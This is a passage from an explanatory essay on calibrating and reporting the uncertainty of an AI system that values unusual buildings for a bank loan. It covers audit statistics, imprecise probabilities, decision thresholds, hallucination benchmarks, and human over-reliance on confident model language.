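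The bank can also check forecasts that it revises while waiting for a sale. If the stated chance of a sale this year drops predictably every month, it was too high at the start. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) presents a calibration test for such repeated forecasts of one outcome.

### An audit plan for 20 judgments a year

Suppose the system values 20 unusual buildings a year. The bank could proceed as follows:

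1. Before using the system, test it on sales from after its training, with the prices hidden, and ask it sets of logically related and reworded questions. Fix any failures before relying on its numbers.
2. For every building, record the full price distribution, the 90% range and the baseline's range before the sale. Keep buildings that fail to sell on the list, and decide in advance how to count them.
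3. After each sale, update the betting score and investigate if it reaches 20.
4. After 20 and 100 outcomes, count the hits, run the PIT test for width, and compare the system's scores with the baseline's.

The table shows the chance of detecting overconfidence in step 4 if the system's errors are larger than its distributions imply. It assumes independent, bell-shaped errors, estimates that are right on average, and a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for each test.

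| Actual errors, compared with those implied | True coverage of 90% ranges | Hit count, one year | PIT test, one year | Hit count, five years | PIT test, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as large | 83% | 25% | 35% | 65% | 83% |
| 1.5 times as large | 73% | 67% | 83% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Twice as large | 59% | 96% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

One year is therefore enough to catch gross overconfidence, including coverage as low as Hobor and colleagues found for population statistics. If errors are twice as large as implied, the betting score would reach 20 after about 15 outcomes on average. It would take about 32 outcomes if errors are 1.5 times as large, and about 160, or eight years, if they are 1.2 times as large. Running several tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so the bank should name one in advance as the main test.

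Even a good result would leave much uncertainty after one year. If 18 of 20 ranges contain the price, the exact 95% interval for the true coverage is 68% to 99%. If 90 of 100 contain it after five years, the interval is 82% to 95%. The comparison with the baseline has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.56 standard deviations after one year and 0.25 after five.

Five years of outcomes are still too few to judge uncertainty about rare events or particular kinds of building. If none of 100 prices collapses, the true rate of collapse could still be 3%. If two of the 20 buildings each year are towers, the bank will have only ten outcomes for towers after five years, and seven hits out of ten would again be inconclusive. Shared market conditions further reduce how much the bank can learn from these outcomes. With a correlation of 0.1 between misses in the same year, the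 100 outcomes provide about as much information as 34 independent ones.

The plan also assumes that the system stays the same for five years, but companies replace their language models much more often than that. The bank could run a new model on the buildings in its records, though their sale prices may be in the model's training data. Otherwise, the bank has to start a new record or assume that the new model's errors resemble the old one's.

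## What should a system report, and when should it decline to answer?

Even five years of sales would leave the bank unsure whether the system's uncertainty about towers is right. Anyone who reads a valuation of the lighthouse has to judge how far to trust it from the report itself. Suppose the bank is considering a loan of 0.72 million and wants to know whether a sale would cover it. The system could answer in several forms:

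| Form | Answer for the lighthouse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One probability | 89% chance that a sale covers the loan | Looks the same whether it comes from 8 sales or 8,000 |
| Range of outcomes | 0.625 to 1.60 million, at a nominal 80% | Doesn't give the chance of covering this particular loan |
| Range of probabilities | 73% to 97% chance that a sale covers the loan | May not settle whether to lend |
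| Words | "A sale will probably cover the loan" | Readers disagree about what "probably" means |
| No answer | "Ask a surveyor" | Withholds what the eight sales do show |

### The weight of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence, meaning how much relevant evidence there is. New relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

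Four of the eight comparables sold above their estimates, so Laplace's rule gives the lighthouse a 50% chance of doing the same. The rule would also give 50% if 400 of 800 buildings had sold above their estimates. If one more building then sold above its estimate, the first probability would rise to 54.5% and the second to 50.06%. Philosophers call a probability's stability under new evidence "resiliency", and those who defend single probabilities argue that it captures the weight of evidence well enough. A system that reports only "50%" leaves out resiliency, but it could easily add how far one more sale would move the figure.

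Others conclude that a single number is the wrong way to describe thin evidence. They use imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief by a set of probability distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion. For the bank, the committee could be every Beta prior with an equivalent sample size of 2. After $k$ of $n$ buildings have sold above their estimates, its members' probabilities for the next building run from

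$$\frac{k}{n+2} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{k+2}{n+2}.$$

That is 40% to 60% after four of eight, and 49.9% to 50.1% after 400 of 800.

### Why not pick one number?

Sometimes the evidence doesn't favor any particular number. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is it that the next object is toothpaste? Isaac Levi, whom Elga quotes in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, thought that in some cases "making a numerically determinate judgment would be unwarranted and arbitrary".

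Treating all possibilities as equally likely gives different results depending on how we describe them. Suppose the bank knows only that the lighthouse costs between 10 and 20 times its yearly rent. If every multiple in that range is equally likely, the chance that it costs less than 15 times the rent is 50%. Equivalently, the yearly rent is between 5% and 10% of the price. If every percentage in that range is equally likely, the same chance is 67%. The philosopher Jake Chandler uses this kind of conflict to argue that no single distribution can express ignorance about a quantity.

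Ranges can also come from exact probabilities. If the system gives an 80% chance that the tower is dry and a 70% chance that the council allows holiday lets, the chance of both is between 50% and 70%. Giving a single figure would require an assumption about how the two are related.

However, the width of the range doesn't reliably measure the weight of evidence. If two equally trustworthy surveyors disagree, the bank can have plenty of evidence and still have a wide range. So a report still needs to describe the evidence itself.

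A committee can also be too broad for evidence to narrow its range. If its members' probabilities for a claim run all the way from 0 to 100%, they will still do so after any ordinary evidence, because some members started too close to certainty for the evidence to move them much. The bank's committee avoids this because none of its members gives the prior more weight than two sales.

### Evidence that widens the range

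The best-known objection to imprecise probabilities is dilation, in which new evidence makes a range wider. The philosopher Roger White made it prominent with a puzzle about a painted coin, and an anonymous phone call to the bank has the same structure. The bank gives the lighthouse a 50% chance of selling above its valuation. A caller says that it will. If the caller is right with probability $r$, whichever way the sale goes, the new probability is

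$$\frac{0.5\,r}{0.5\,r + 0.5\,(1-r)} = r.$$

If the bank has no idea how reliable the caller is, $r$ could be anything, and the bank's range widens from exactly 50% to 0–100%. The same would happen if the caller said the opposite, so the bank knows before answering that the call will widen its range. White argues that this is irrational, since a person who knows what she will believe tomorrow should believe it today. Dilation also casts doubt on a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never makes decisions worse on average.

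Defenders point out that every member of the committee behaves sensibly. A member who trusts the caller moves to 90%, and one who thinks the caller is lying moves to 10%. If the caller had said the opposite, the first would have moved to 10% and the second to 90%. So the two calls lead to different sets of beliefs, although both sets have the same endpoints. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories.

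These replies make dilation look less paradoxical, but a range of 0–100% is still useless to the bank. In practice, a system should state what is known about the source. If anonymous callers are right between 40% and 70% of the time, the range after the call is 40% to 70%.

### When to act on a probability

Suppose an action gains $b$ if it turns out to be right and loses $c$ if it turns out to be wrong, while doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If the probability of being right is $p$, the expected gain from acting is

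$$pb - (1-p)c,$$

which is positive exactly when

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If the bank earns 40,000 when a sale would cover the loan and loses 200,000 when it wouldn't, the threshold is 200/240, or 83%. The probability that a sale covers the loan depends on what the bank assumes:

| Assumption | Chance that a sale covers the loan | Expected gain from lending |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar buildings found no buyer and count as failures | 73% | −25,000 |
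| The eight comparables alone | 89% | +13,000 |
| Bell-shaped errors, with ten observations borrowed from ordinary homes | 97% | +32,000 |

The range includes probabilities above and below the threshold, so it doesn't settle whether to lend. Under a cautious rule, the bank judges each option by its worst expected gain and refuses the loan. Under a permissive rule, which Levi favored, the bank may choose any action that is best under at least one probability in the set, so it may lend or refuse. A Bayesian would average the three assumptions. Equal weights give 86%, so the bank should lend, but giving the first assumption twice the weight of each of the others gives 82.7%, so the bank should refuse.

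Elga objects that this looseness can permit foolish choices. Someone offers you two bets, one after the other, on the same toss of a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a profit of 5. But if your probability for heads spans the whole range from 0 to 100%, the expected value of each bet ranges from −10 to 15, so many rules let you refuse both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has since acknowledged that a certain kind of rule forbids this, though critics say the rule leads to odd choices in other cases. Bradley, who defends imprecise probabilities in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, still concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

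The bank can also investigate before deciding whether to lend. Suppose a surveyor could tell for certain whether a sale would cover the loan, for a fee of $k$. The bank would then lend only when it was safe, so its expected gain would be $pb - k$. This is better than lending straight away if $p < 1 - k/c$, and better than refusing straight away if $p > k/b$. With a fee of 10,000, the surveyor is worth hiring whenever $p$ is between 25% and 95%, which includes nearly all of the bank's range. The bank can therefore tell that it should investigate even though it can't say which probability is right. No real surveyor could be certain about a lighthouse, so the range of $p$ that justifies the fee is actually narrower.

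A phone call might be enough to settle the decision. The low end of the range comes from the two buildings that did not sell. If their owners withdrew them for reasons unrelated to price, the range becomes 89% to 97%, entirely above the threshold. The bank could also offer a smaller loan. If that loan would earn 30,000 or lose 60,000, the threshold drops to 67%, below the whole range.

A range of probabilities is therefore most useful before the final decision, because it shows whether a disputed assumption could change that decision. If the bank has to decide now, it will act as if the probability were on one side of the threshold.

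### How often models answer when they don't know

A developer who trains a model to decline below some level of confidence has chosen one threshold for all its users. The benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows how differently current models behave. It asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct:

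$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}.$$

Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give the right one. In October 2026, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's newest models.

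The benchmark also has a net score, which adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores the rest. With equal gains and losses, the threshold for answering is 50%. The bank loses five times as much on a bad loan as it gains on a good one, so a score that suits it would subtract five points. The published figures are enough to work out both scores for four models, apart from rounding:

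| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Score with five points off for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 19 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | −21 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 38 |

Fable 5.2 has the best net score by a wide margin because it answers far more questions correctly. With the bank's penalty, both Gemini models overtake it, and the gap between those two is too small to mean much. Fable and Carbon switch order when the penalty for a wrong answer is about three times the reward for a right one.

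Abstaining also withholds some answers that would have been right. A system that is seldom right will still give few correct answers, however well it chooses when to decline. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that Argon answered 50% correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63%, but their net scores were 42 and 43. Argon made up nearly all of the gap by declining more often. These figures don't show how many of the 13 points it lost by declining and how many by having less knowledge. For the bank, withholding an answer is a loss only if the answer had more than an 83% chance of being right.

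The hallucination rate is a poor measure of caution on its own. Fable's rate is 12/21, or 57%. If Fable correctly answered some of the questions it now declines, amounting to 1% of all questions, its rate would rise to 12/20, or 60%, even though the model had only improved. The rate also counts every wrong answer as a guess, but a model may have learned something false.

A system asked for an estimate rarely has to choose between answering and staying silent. For the lighthouse, it can decline to give a 90% range and give an 80% range instead. It should decline entirely only if it has nothing relevant to offer, or if readers would rely on the number despite any warnings.

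### What people make of confident words

The last condition matters because people rely heavily on confident language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and include a phrase in each answer expressing how certain they were. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers, such as those with "I am 100% sure", were wrong 15% of the time, compared with about 22% for all its answers, so strong wording was only a weak sign of accuracy. For two Llama 3.1 models, strongly worded answers were wrong 39% and 49% of the time, and strength of wording had no clear relation to accuracy. These models are from 2024, and current ones probably make fewer such errors.

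Rathi and colleagues measured reliance by showing bilingual people difficult geography questions with only the beginning of a model's answer, such as "I think it's…", and having them choose between relying on the model and looking up the answer themselves. Participants relied on confident phrases in every language, at rates the researchers consider risky given how often such answers are wrong. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Models hedge more in Japanese, so the extra hedging gave people less protection than one might expect.

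People relied even more on plain answers, which had no phrase about confidence. Reporting a valuation as just "1.0 million" is therefore not neutral. Words are also imprecise. When three people per language sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong, their agreement was only 0.26 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A bank with a threshold of 83% can't tell whether "probably" is above it.

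The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose standards professional valuers in many countries follow, tells valuers to declare "material valuation uncertainty" when a valuation is much less certain than usual. The reasons can include a disrupted market, limited information or an unusual property, so a valuation of the lighthouse could qualify. In March 2020, when the pandemic left few recent sales to compare with, British valuers included this declaration in a large share of their reports, and several property funds suspended withdrawals.

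The usual declaration of uncertainty advises more caution than normal but gives no range or probability, so a lender can't tell how much more caution is needed. RICS also discourages standard caveats, since the uncertainty is particular to each valuation. The same concern applies to an AI system that attaches one warning to every answer, whether it is valuing an ordinary flat or a lighthouse, because readers soon learn to skip the warning.

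### A report on the lighthouse

An honest report on one case should let the reader see how much evidence there is, how somebody chose it, and which assumptions produce the numbers. It should also give the result for another reasonable reference class and name the facts that would change the answer. For the lighthouse, it could look like this:

> The lighthouse would probably sell for between 0.625 and 1.60 million (80% range), with a central estimate of 1.0 million. The range comes from eight sales of converted towers, mills and chapels near the coast in the past ten years. The bank set the selection rule before looking up any prices. Two more buildings met the rule but didn't sell. The chance that the price falls in the range is 89% without those two and 73% if they count as failures. Eight sales can't support a 90% range without an assumption about the shape of the errors. Assuming a bell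 curve gives a 90% range of 0.63 to 1.72 million. Adding the system's errors on ordinary homes, counted as ten observations, narrows it to 0.75 to 1.44 million, which is probably too narrow because the system values unusual buildings less accurately. The chance of a price below 0.5 million is between 0 and 11% based on the sales alone. The bell curve gives about 1%, but that figure depends mostly on the assumed shape. One guess, generated by a language model, is that the system values converted towers 10% too high. The central estimate doesn't include this guess. Including it could lower the estimate to 0.94 million, depending on how much weight it gets. All of this assumes that nothing important sets the lighthouse apart from the eight buildings. Damp in the tower or a fall in the market would make the range unreliable. The easiest useful check is to ask why the two buildings didn't sell.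 The system has no record yet on valuing lighthouses.

The report contains no verdict on the loan, because the threshold for accepting it depends on the lender's gains and losses. Another lender with a threshold of 70% could accept the same loan without making any calls. The report's first line should include the range as well as the estimate, because some readers will stop there and people readily rely on plain statements.
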